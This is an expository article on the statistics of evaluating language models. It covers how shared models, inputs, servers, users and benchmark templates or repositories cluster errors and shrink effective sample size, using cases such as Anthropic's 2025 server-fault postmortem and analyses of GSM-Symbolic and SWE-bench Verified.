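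How much a model changes between versions seems to depend on what researchers measure. Lin cites a study that found substantial differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several tasks, and another in which the personality scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed stable over about four months and two versions. A developer with records of a dozen updates can estimate the typical change, but a customer who has seen only one version can't. The customer may not know when the version changes, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

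Milička separates two kinds of claims about AI systems in general. The first is that some model can do a particular thing. Data from many prompts on one model can firmly establish this, and so refute the claim that no model can do it. The second is an estimate of how often AI systems make a certain mistake. This requires the between-model variance, which can't be calculated from one model, so Lin's objection applies in full.

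The problem changes again when researchers use a model to simulate people, for example by asking it to answer a survey as a thousand respondents of different ages, incomes and political views, and treating the answers as evidence about the public. Lin reports that simulated participants reproduced human behaviour in some classic experiments but not the wisdom of crowds. The average of many people's guesses is accurate because their separate errors cancel out, but the simulated participants did not have separate errors.

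Replacing n with n_eff cannot fix such a study, because the shared error may be a bias that would persist across many models trained on similar text. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* why even accurate simulations can mislead. Suppose a researcher wants to know how donations depend on political affiliation, Z, and the model's predictions differ from the true donations by an error ε. The estimated effect of affiliation is then off by Cov(Z, ε)/Var(Z). Even small errors that average zero will bias the estimate if they are positive for one party and negative for the other. In a simulation they cite, a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, but 95 percent confidence intervals based on its labels contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

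Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 studies in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. Simulated answers also tend to vary less than human ones, which makes naive intervals even narrower.

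Hullman and colleagues recommend calibration with human data. In the simplest version, the researcher averages many simulated answers, then adds the average difference between human and simulated answers in a smaller group with both. This removes the model's bias if the smaller group represents the population. The human sample still limits the precision. If simulated answers are plentiful and the analyst weights them optimally, n_eff approaches n/(1 − r²), where n is now the number of people and r is the correlation between their answers and the model's predictions. With 500 people and r = 0.5, n_eff is 667, and a million more simulated respondents would not raise it.

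### When a comparison removes the shared error

Researchers often want to know a difference rather than a level, for example whether a model makes more mistakes in Welsh than in English. If the shared model's peculiarities raise the error rate equally in both languages, they don't affect the difference, just as the miscalibrated laboratory machine didn't affect the difference between treatment groups. Souza-Rodrigues proves more generally that when common shocks add to the outcome separately from the explanatory variable, researchers can learn the slope of a regression from the data but not its level.

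The cancellation fails if models differ in the size of the gap itself. Andrews shows that a test is valid only if the estimate of the parameter being tested converges to its true value despite the shock; otherwise, the test statistic grows without limit. Andrews also covers shocks that affect some units more than others, such as a flaw confined to Welsh.

Suppose, as an invented example, that models have the same average error rate in two languages, but that the gap between the languages has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across models. A researcher tests one model with 5,000 users in each language and an error rate of about 5 percent. The naive standard error of the difference is 0.44 points, and the test finds a significant gap for about 43 percent of models instead of 5 percent. With 500,000 users in each language, it finds one for about 93 percent.

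The models these tests examine really do have the gaps, but a significant result is not evidence that language models in general are worse in one language. Taking differences therefore protects against variation in overall quality but not against variation in the difference itself.

### One therapist for a whole treatment

Psychotherapy trials had this problem well before anyone tested language models. Patients do better with some therapists than with others, and *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* cites a meta-analysis in which these differences between therapists accounted for 5 percent of the variation in outcomes. If one therapist treats everyone in one arm of a trial and another treats everyone in the other, a better result in one arm may be due to the therapist rather than the therapy.

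With a ρ of 0.05 and 50 patients per arm, a naive test would find a difference between two equally good therapies in about 30 percent of such trials. With 500 patients per arm, it would do so in about 71 percent. For a claim about the therapy, each arm gives at most as much information as 1/ρ, or 20, independent patients.

A trial that compares an AI tutor with ordinary lessons has the same weakness if every pupil in the AI arm uses the same model. The arms may also need different corrections. Walwyn (2017) recommends estimating a separate intraclass correlation for each arm of a therapy trial. If 30 teachers give the ordinary lessons, an analyst can estimate how much teachers differ, but can't estimate how much models differ when the AI arm uses only one.

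The two standard remedies are to assign several therapists at random to each therapy or to have the same therapists deliver both. *Orthogonal Factorial Designs for Trials of Therapist‐Delivered Interventions* calls a trial crossed when every therapist delivers every therapy. Researchers who compare two sets of instructions for an AI tutor could likewise try both on each of several models. A crossed trial removes differences in general skill from the comparison, but not a therapist's preference for one of the therapies or a model's tendency to do better with one set of instructions.

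The precedent is imperfect because hardly anyone needs a precise estimate for one therapist, who may see a few dozen patients in a trial. A single model can serve millions of people, so its own error rate is often worth knowing. But a trial report that draws a conclusion about a therapy, or about "AI tutoring", is making a broader claim that extends to therapists or models it didn't test.

### When users share an input as well as a model

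For a given θ, errors in the answers different users receive are independent only if the users choose their questions independently. If many people submit the same document, or many software agents work on the same record, the answers they receive may agree much more often. This affects even a claim about a single version of the model.

In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested how strong such agreement can be. They formed groups of four agents, each a separate call to the same model, and asked each agent, without letting it communicate with the others, whether it would participate in an activity. The group's goal was for one third of its members to participate, and its loss was the squared difference between the actual fraction and one third. If each agent participates independently with probability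 one third, the expected loss is (1/3)(2/3)/4, or about 0.056.

The prompts included an identifier, a random 128-bit number with no bearing on the task. The choices of two models, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, still tended to follow it, and agents usually participated if the number was in the lowest third of its range. When each agent had its own identifier, this worked about as well as tossing a weighted coin, with losses between 0.041 and 0.051.

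When all four agents received the same identifier, the average participation rate barely changed, but 91 percent of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88 percent of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 19 and 22 percent expected from independent choices. The loss was 3.5 to 3.8 times what it would have been with independent choices. Because the average barely changed, this ratio is roughly the design effect, which can be at most 4 for four agents. It corresponds to a ρ between 0.83 and 0.93, so the effective sample size of the four agents was little more than one.

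Sharing a model and a prompt was not enough to produce this effect. With no identifier in the prompt, 39 percent of the GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous, close to the 33 percent expected from independent choices. Telling agents with a shared identifier to choose at random and independently of the other agents only partly reduced the effect. After that instruction, 61 percent of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 69 percent of the Gemini groups were still unanimous, compared with an expected 18 and 40 percent, respectively.

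Unlike the variance between models, this correlation can be seen in data from one model. Ezaki and colleagues could estimate it because each of their 64 groups had a different identifier, which made each identifier a cluster. In practice, this means counting distinct inputs as well as users. The study's values of ρ may not apply to deployed systems, because its agents made single decisions on artificial inputs, without tools or earlier conversation. Just renaming the identifier so that it appeared to belong to a record instead of an agent weakened the effect considerably, and 21 of the study's 89 advance predictions failed.

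### What several models make possible

With several models, an analyst can estimate Var(θ). The observed error rates vary because the models differ and because each has a limited number of users. Subtracting the variance due to limited users, about θ(1 − θ)/n for a model with n users, leaves an estimate of Var(θ).

Spreading the same users over more models also makes the average more precise. If 10,000 users are split equally between 5 models, and the standard deviation between models is again 2 points, n_eff rises from 117 to about 560 and the standard error falls to 0.92 points. With 20 models and 500 users each, n_eff is about 1,900 and the standard error is 0.50 points. These figures assume the models are independent draws, which is optimistic because, as Milička notes, developers train them on similar data and sometimes on one another's output.

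A handful of models gives only a rough estimate of the variance. Suppose an analyst knows the error rates of 5 models almost exactly and finds a standard deviation of 2 points. If error rates are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.2 to 5.7 points. With 20 models, it would run from 1.5 to 2.9. Lin similarly suggests using about 20 models for a stable estimate and treating results from fewer than five as descriptions of the models tested.

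Many customers use more than one model, so they don't fall into separate clusters. A firm might send 70 percent of its queries to model A and 30 percent to model B. If the models' error rates are independent, the covariance between two firms' error rates is Var(θ) multiplied by the sum, over all models, of the product of the two firms' shares. For two firms that both split their queries this way, the covariance is 0.58 × Var(θ). For a firm that uses only A and a firm that uses only B, it is zero. The firms' locations and industries don't enter the calculation.

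Economists have studied this structure in regional data. A shift-share design estimates how national shocks to industries affect regions, using each region's mix of industries as its exposure. *Shift-Share Designs* (Adão, Kolesár and Morales, 2018) used real employment changes, wage changes and industry mixes from 722 regions of the United States, but replaced the industry shocks with random numbers, so the true effect was zero. Across 30,000 repetitions, tests that should have found an effect 5 percent of the time found one up to 55 percent of the time. Clustering the standard errors by state lowered the maximum only to about 45 percent.

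Clustering by state failed because regions with similar industries have similar unexplained changes, even when they are far apart. Adão and colleagues therefore group the errors by industry. For each industry, their method adds up the regions' residuals, weighted by how much each region depends on that industry, and calculates the standard error from the variation in these totals. If every region had only one industry, this would be the same as clustering by industry. When they reanalysed a well-known study of Chinese import competition, the confidence intervals widened by 23 to 66 percent, but the effects remained significant. In a second application, the intervals barely changed.

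The same method could be used to study how changes in AI models affect the firms that use them, with models taking the place of industries. Changes in different models would have to be as good as random and independent of one another, and there would have to be many models. Adão and colleagues had 396 industries, and found that their method still gives too many false positives when there are few industries or when one is much larger than the rest. The market for AI models may well be like that. If three models serve 70, 20 and 10 percent of all users, the squares of the shares add up to 0.54. The variance between models then affects the overall error rate as much as if users were split equally between 1.9 models. With a ρ of 0.0084, n_eff cannot exceed 220, however many users there are.

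## The Claude server faults of August and September 2025

For a claim about one version of a model, each answer counts as a full observation as long as the answers are independent. They may not be, because companies run a popular model on many servers, and a fault on some servers affects everyone whose requests go to them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three such faults in its Claude models.

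### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic offers Claude through its own programming interface (API) and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

On 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers that engineers had set up for an upcoming feature, which would allow inputs of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words). At first, this affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced the load between servers caused more requests to be misrouted, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September.

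A second fault began on 25 August, when engineers installed a wrong configuration on TPU servers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining fault came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks at random among the most likely ones. The TPU servers used an approximate method to find these tokens quickly, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed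 the workaround in late August. The same prompt could then work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

### Why the faults went unnoticed

Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports apart from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a common cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in load balancing.

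Faults of this kind are also hard to detect from an average error rate. Suppose a model is wrong 5 percent of the time on the right servers and 10 percent on the wrong ones. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the overall error rate rises by 0.04 percentage points, and an analyst would need about 2.3 million independent requests for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If 16 percent are misrouted, the rate rises by 0.8 points, and about 6,100 requests are enough. An analyst who knew which type of server had answered each request could compare the two types directly and would need only about 435 requests to each.

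Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve its customers. An evaluation's sensitivity depends on its statistical method as well as its questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a test for comparing a model with a baseline version and reports that the test can detect a 0.3 percent drop in accuracy.

### Sticky routing

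Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Each user's requests therefore formed a cluster.

Suppose an analyst samples 1,000 requests during an hour in which 16 percent are misrouted. If the requests are independent, the standard error is √(0.16 × 0.84/1,000), or 1.2 percentage points. If instead 50 users send 20 requests each, and each user's requests all go to the same server, the sample contains only 50 independent assignments. The standard error is then √(0.16 × 0.84/50), or 5.2 points, and a 95 percent interval around an estimate of 16 percent runs from about 6 to 26 percent instead of from 14 to 18. If the correlation between two requests from the same user were 0.5, instead of the extreme case of 1, the standard error would be 3.8 points.

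The correct standard error depends on how the analyst collects the requests as well as on the routing. A random sample of 1,000 requests from a log of millions would rarely include the same user twice, so the smaller standard error would be right despite sticky routing. The larger one would be right if the analyst recruited 50 people and recorded everything they asked.

Sticky routing also concentrates misrouted requests among fewer users, without changing the total number. With perfectly sticky routing, about 8 of the 50 users would have all 20 requests misrouted and the other 42 would have none. If each request were routed independently, 97 percent of users would have at least one misrouted request, and the average user would have about three.

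Anthropic found that about 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. The share of messages misrouted could have been much lower, because a frequent user has many chances to be affected. If each message independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 200 messages would have an 80 percent chance of at least one misrouted message. Estimating the correlation within users would require each user's total and misrouted message counts, which the postmortem does not include.

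### What a test on one server type misses

Misrouting was far rarer on the cloud services, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affecting fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests on Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect these services. A researcher who sent 10,000 requests through Vertex AI would have expected at most 0.04 misrouted requests, or in practice none. That test could have given a precise error rate for Claude on Vertex AI, but it would not have measured the error rate on Anthropic's own API.

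A researcher who tests only one type of server cannot detect variation between types, just as data from one clinic cannot show variation between clinics. A shared model name does not guarantee that this variation is negligible. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked 31 commercial endpoints (access points through which a provider offers a model) for four of Meta's openly released Llama models and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the original model.

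Endpoints also change over time. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the endpoint hasn't changed, partly because of other requests in the same batch, so the researchers used a permutation test to identify lasting shifts. They detected 9 changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks, or about 2.2 per endpoint per year, and 0.8 per endpoint per year at Chutes. The method costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1 prices. It can detect a change, but not whether the answers have become worse.

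### The clusters in a deployment

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another series of quality problems, in spring 2026, to three changes. From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code gave its models less time to reason by default. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to keep answers short reduced code quality, by 3 percent on one evaluation. The API was unaffected this time, so researchers testing the models through it would have missed all three problems.

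Together, the two incidents provide examples of most of the clusters a deployment can have.

| Cluster | What its requests share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Subject matter, habits and often a server | Sticky routing in August 2025 |
| Conversation | Earlier messages and answers | Deleted reasoning in March and April 2026 |
| Repeated question | The same input | Four agents with one random identifier |
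| Server | Chips, software and settings | Corrupted output on TPU servers |
| Time of release | The code and instructions in use | The instruction to keep answers short |

The time of day may matter even between releases. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They scored 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 and averaged each group of ten. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20 percent of the variance of these averages. Taken at face value, this corresponds to a ρ of about 0.024 between individual answers from the same group. Answers collected in one sitting would then be worth at most about 41 independent answers for estimating the model's long-run score, no matter how many a researcher collected.

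That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because averages of ten answers vary by chance, and the highest peaks account for some of the variance even in random data. The data also had no peak at exactly 24 hours, which Tschisgale and Wulff attribute to a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. They suggest that providers may save computing power when demand is high, but they did not test this explanation. Anthropic denies ever reducing Claude's quality because of demand or the time of day. Spreading a test over several days is still an easy precaution.

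### Choosing and combining clusters

*Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) recommends adjusting for a cluster only if the researcher sampled whole clusters or a treatment was assigned to whole clusters. In the illustration with 50 users, the analyst samples users and the routing assigns each user to a server, so clustering by user is enough. Conversations need no separate correction because each belongs to one user.

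Users and questions are harder to handle because they cross: one user asks many questions, and many users ask the same one. Economists often use a two-way clustered standard error for such data, which *On Using The Two-Way Cluster-Robust Standard Errors* (2023) credits to Cameron, Gelbach and Miller and to Thompson, both in 2011. Its square is

V = V_user + V_question − V_both

V_user is the variance estimate with clustering by user, and V_question is the estimate with clustering by question. Each estimate includes the pairs of requests that share both a user and a question, so the formula subtracts V_both, the estimate with clustering by user-question combination. This subtraction can make V negative in small samples. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) warns of numerical problems when clusters are few, small or unbalanced, and proposes a permutation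 test instead.

Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, show which of two crossed clusters matters more. Their example is a million views of online advertisements, with 10,000 users and 1,000 different ads. Their model implies that the design effect of a plain average is

1 + (ν_A − 1)ρ_A + (ν_B − 1)ρ_B

Here ν_A is the average number of views that share a user with a given view, counting the view itself, and ν_B is the average number that share an ad with it, counted the same way. If the views are evenly spread, ν_A is 100 and ν_B is 1,000. With a ρ of 0.01 for both, the design effect is about 12 and n_eff is about 83,500. Accounting only for clustering by user would give an n_eff of about 500,000, which is about six times too high. If ten groups of servers replaced the ads, n_eff would be only about 9,800 even with a ρ of 0.001 for servers,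 because each group would handle 100,000 requests.

A clustered standard error is unreliable with only ten groups, and even less reliable with Anthropic's three kinds of chip. If the claim concerns only the servers in use, the analyst can treat the server types as fixed, test each one separately, and weight its error rate by its share of traffic. A fault confined to one type is then much easier to see, but the result doesn't cover servers or releases that Anthropic may introduce later.

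Bakshy and Eckles also used Facebook data to simulate experiments in which the treatment had no average effect. Clustering by user was often enough, because the same ads appeared in both the treatment and control groups and their effects largely cancelled. But when a treatment improves results for some items and worsens them for others, the analyst may have to account for items too. A company that tests a new instruction on half its users has the same problem if the instruction works better on one type of server than on another.

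### Ratings from users

Companies also judge their models by users' ratings, which are clustered by user and mostly missing because few people rate every answer. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, correct for both problems. Let Yᵢ be the rating of answer i, and let Rᵢ be 1 if the user gave a rating and 0 otherwise. The analyst fits one model that predicts the rating, μ̂ᵢ, and another that predicts the probability of receiving one, π̂ᵢ. The estimated average is

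θ̂ = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ μ̂ᵢ + Rᵢ(Yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)/π̂ᵢ ]

The estimate starts with a predicted rating for every answer, then corrects for the prediction errors found on the rated ones. Rated answers of a kind that users seldom rate get more weight, because each stands for many unrated ones. The method is called doubly robust because only one of its two models has to be right, either the one that predicts ratings or the one that predicts which answers get rated. In a simulation with 10,000 observations in clusters of 100, the mean squared error was about 0.06 when at least one model was right and 2.58 when both were wrong.

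To compute the standard error, Zeng and colleagues sum the bracketed terms for each user before squaring, as in ordinary clustering. In their simulations, only these clustered intervals achieved 95 percent coverage. They also show why the number of users can overstate the effective sample size. If 5,000 people give one rating each and 50 heavy users give 100 identical ratings each, there are 10,000 ratings from 5,050 people, but n_eff is only about 198 because the heavy users contribute almost all the variance.

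Zeng and colleagues then applied the method to OpenAssistant, a public collection of 81,937 messages in 9,808 branching conversations. People had rated the messages for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. The researchers deleted some ratings so they could compare each estimate with the average of the full data. When deletion depended on the message itself, intervals calculated without adjusting for the missing ratings did not contain that average. The doubly robust estimates were closer, but for humour the interval calculated assuming independence still missed the average, while the clustered one contained it. When deletion depended on the earlier conversation, clustered intervals were at least 10 percent wider than naive ones, which implies a design effect of at least 1.21.

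This test used conversations as clusters, so it does not show how strongly ratings from the same user are correlated. A single interval that misses is weak evidence, so the simulations are better evidence for clustering.

The correction for missing ratings assumes that the recorded information explains who gives a rating. During the Claude faults, users on a bad server may have been more likely to complain. If the data don't include the server, and the fault can't be detected from the text of the answers, the estimated average will be biased. Clustering by user will widen the interval around that average but won't remove the bias.

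## Benchmarks whose questions share templates or repositories

Most published figures on how well language models perform come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known correct answers. Benchmark designers often get many questions from one source, for example by asking a dozen questions about the same passage, putting different numbers into the same arithmetic problem, or taking many programming tasks from the same software project. Researchers usually know which questions share a source, so benchmarks are the closest match to the cluster samples for which statisticians developed the design effect.

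### Questions as a sample

Clustered standard errors came to language model evaluation through Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger population of questions that the designers could have asked. The score then estimates the model's underlying skill, and the standard error measures how much the score would vary with a different set of questions. If the designers drew the questions in groups, Miller recommends the clustered standard error:

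SE² = SE_naive² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢ,c − s̄)(sⱼ,c − s̄)

Here sᵢ,c is the score on question i in cluster c, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of questions. The sum adds the within-cluster correlation that the naive standard error leaves out.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns of the table come from the design effect, which is the square of the ratio between the two standard errors.

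| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ naive SE | n_eff | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 | 0.09 |

The values of ρ for DROP and RACE-H are rough because the calculation uses the average number of questions per passage, though the number varies. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a reasonable approximation. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals for reading benchmarks in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models were probably too narrow.

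Whether to treat the questions as a sample depends on what the claim is about. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that if a claim concerns only the questions in the benchmark, the gap between two models is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test. But few people care about 250 particular arithmetic problems, so Miller's assumption that the questions are a sample suits most uses of a benchmark. The model can be treated as fixed, as long as the claim is about its skill and not that of other models.

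When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and clustering the standard errors of those differences. The subtraction cancels the difficulty that both models share, but clustering still matters if each model is better at some of the passages.

### Ten templates or a hundred

A team planning an evaluation has to decide how many questions to ask and how many sources to take them from. Qiu tested whether the design effect can predict how the number of sources affects precision. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns grade-school maths problems into templates and fills each template with different details. Qiu took 250 templates with 20 variants each and had a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempt every problem 64 times. Qiu then drew many sets of 100 problems that had the same mix of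 difficulty levels but came from different numbers of templates.

The table shows how much the model's score varied across 1,000 sets of each kind, and how often a naive 95 percent interval contained the model's score on the whole pool. The last column gives the result of the textbook formula with Qiu's estimate of ρ, 0.74.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of naive interval | n_eff |
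|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 100 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 57 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 25 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 13 |

With ten variants of each of ten templates, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the 100 problems are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. Adding more variants of the same templates would hardly help, because n_eff cannot exceed 10/0.74, or 13.5. The naive interval is about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the true spread more than triples across the rows.

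Qiu warns that teams that test many candidate models on small subsets of a benchmark could mistake a 10-point difference for an improvement. The risk is greatest when the candidates answer different subsets, because much of the variation in template difficulty cancels out when they all answer the same one.

### Why the textbook formula fell short

Qiu estimated ρ from templates based on 15 of the original maths problems. With that estimate, the textbook formula predicts that the standard deviation with 10 templates should be √7.66, or 2.77, times as large as with 100. The measured ratio on templates based on the other 85 problems was 3.52. Across the three concentrated designs, the formula's predictions were 13 to 21 percent too low.

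The error arose because the formula treats the supply of templates as infinite. If a researcher draws n of N units without replacement, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 − n/N, known in survey sampling as the finite-population correction (*PPI is the Difference Estimator*, 2026). If the researcher draws all N, this factor is zero and no sampling error remains.

To get 100 templates, Qiu had to use much of the pool: 40 of the 85 templates at the first difficulty level, 30 of 85 at the second and 30 of 40 at the third. At the third level the factor is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25, which removes three quarters of the variance due to the choice of templates. Over all three levels, the correction removes about half of that variance, compared with about 5 percent for a sample of only 10 templates. Scores from 100 templates therefore vary less than the textbook formula assumes, which makes the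 ratio larger. With corrections for both templates and variants, Qiu's predicted ratio was 3.49.

The right factor again depends on the claim. The finite-population corrections are essential for planning how closely a subset will match the score on this particular pool. If the 10 templates represent a much larger supply, the right factor for widening a naive interval is the textbook one, about 2.8.

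### Tasks from the same repository

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 Python repositories. Qiu analysed the public results of 129 AI systems and estimated a ρ of only 0.037 for a typical system. This is probably because two tasks from one repository involve the same code but different faults, whereas two variants of a template are nearly the same problem.

Concentrating the tasks therefore reduces precision much less than it does on GSM-Symbolic. With 40 tasks drawn at random, the score had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, it was 9.0 points, and Qiu calculates that these 40 tasks gave about the same precision as 26 random ones. Taking five tasks from each of eight repositories was slightly more precise than drawing 40 at random. Only ten repositories have five or more tasks, so eight of them cover most of the available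 variety, while a random draw leaves the mix of repositories to chance.

The loss is greater on the full benchmark. If the 500 tasks were split evenly among the 12 repositories, each repository would have about 42, and the full set would provide about as much information on Python repositories in general as 200 independent tasks. The actual split is very uneven, which lowers the figure below 200.

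The choice of repositories can also cause bias, which n_eff does not measure. Qiu gave every eligible repository the same chance of selection, however many tasks it had, and the resulting scores averaged 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks. Adjusting for task difficulty removed most of this bias.

### Too few clusters to measure their variance

An analyst who already has results from a few sources might try to correct the interval with those results alone. A common method is the cluster bootstrap, which treats all the questions from one source as a cluster. The analyst randomly draws as many clusters as the original sample had, with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recalculated scores indicates the uncertainty.

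Resampling repositories cannot work with only one repository, because every new sample contains the same 40 tasks. The interval has no width, and Qiu found that its coverage was zero. With two repositories, A and B, a new sample can contain A twice, B twice, or one of each. The middle 95 percent of these samples' scores runs from A's score to B's, so the interval includes the true score only if A's and B's scores fall on opposite sides of it, which happens about half the time. Qiu measured a coverage of 53 percent for two repositories, 82 percent for four and 91 percent for eight. On GSM-Symbolic, coverage was 85 percent with 10 templates and 97 percent with 50.

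A larger multiplier than 1.96 can restore coverage if cluster averages are roughly normally distributed. The multiplier would be only 2.26 with ten clusters, but it would be 12.7 with two, which would usually make the interval too wide to be useful.

The clustered standard error has the same weakness. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small benchmarks of up to 100 questions in which each cluster had its own success rate. Intervals based on Miller's formula contained the true score less often than they should have. The researchers recommend Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior assumption about how much success rates vary between clusters. With few clusters, the result depends heavily on that assumption.

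Having few clusters also makes rankings hard to interpret. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) resampled the tasks of SWE-bench Verified to see which of 173 systems could plausibly be among the best. The leading group contained 13 systems when they resampled individual tasks, but only 4 when they let all tasks from a repository vary together. The smaller group does not show that clustering makes the ranking more certain, because the first method used samples of 268 tasks, which makes scores vary about 37 percent more than with the full 500 tasks to which the second method was calibrated. Xu and colleagues describe the second method as a stress test because it has only 12 clusters.

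### Borrowing ρ from earlier results

If an evaluation lacks information about variation between sources, an analyst can estimate ρ from a pilot study or from earlier systems' results, then multiply the naive standard error by the square root of the design effect.

For ten variants of ten templates, the naive standard error was about 3.4 points. Multiplying it by the borrowed factor of 2.77 gives 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. Across Qiu's concentrated designs on GSM-Symbolic, the widened intervals had 93 to 98 percent coverage. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu estimated ρ from 10 randomly chosen systems and applied it to the other 119. Coverage was 94 to 95 percent, even with a single repository. Estimating ρ from only three earlier systems worked nearly as well.

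The success with one repository was partly luck. The borrowed factor was 1.57, but the standard deviation was only 1.16 times as large as for random tasks. The unnecessary width probably helped to offset the bias. The borrowed value also suits a typical system better than it suits any particular one. Most systems' own ρ was between 0.007 and 0.073, and scores varied more for systems with a higher ρ when their tasks came from only two repositories. Qiu suggests planning with the borrowed value and estimating the new system's own ρ once it has results.

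Neither test shows that ρ can transfer to a different model and to new sources at the same time. On GSM-Symbolic, the pilot and the evaluation used different templates but the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, they used different systems but the same 500 tasks, and many of the systems shared an underlying model or other software. These similarities may partly explain the good results there.

Borrowing an estimate takes the least computation when earlier results are already public. The GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one 100-problem evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if a team uses the estimate for several evaluations. A smaller pilot would be less reliable. With 15 original problems, predictions of the increase in standard deviation were usually between 11 percent too low and 16 percent too high. With six, they ranged from 38 percent too low to 20 percent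 too high.

### Why the repair failed for pass@16

The results so far use pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. Researchers also report pass@16, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Borrowing ρ did not work for pass@16, because the widened intervals covered the true value only 85 percent of the time with 20 templates and 76 percent with 10.

The two measures have different values of ρ because extra attempts hide many differences between templates. If a model solves variants of one template 30 percent of the time and variants of another 60 percent of the time, it will almost certainly solve a variant of either within 16 attempts. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives a similar example from a collection of documents, in which the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating the median but about 621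 for the 95th percentile. An analyst must therefore estimate ρ separately for each measure.

For pass@16, Qiu's estimates of ρ had a median of 0.28 but ranged from 0 to 0.61, depending on which problems were in the pilot. One likely reason is that 16 attempts at a problem give only one yes-or-no result, so with four variants per template, the pilot had little data for separating real differences between templates from chance. The textbook factor may also omit features of the sampling plan that matter more for pass@16. A pilot with 24 original problems raised coverage to 88 and 82 percent, still well below the target. Qiu recommends marking such intervals as uncalibrated.

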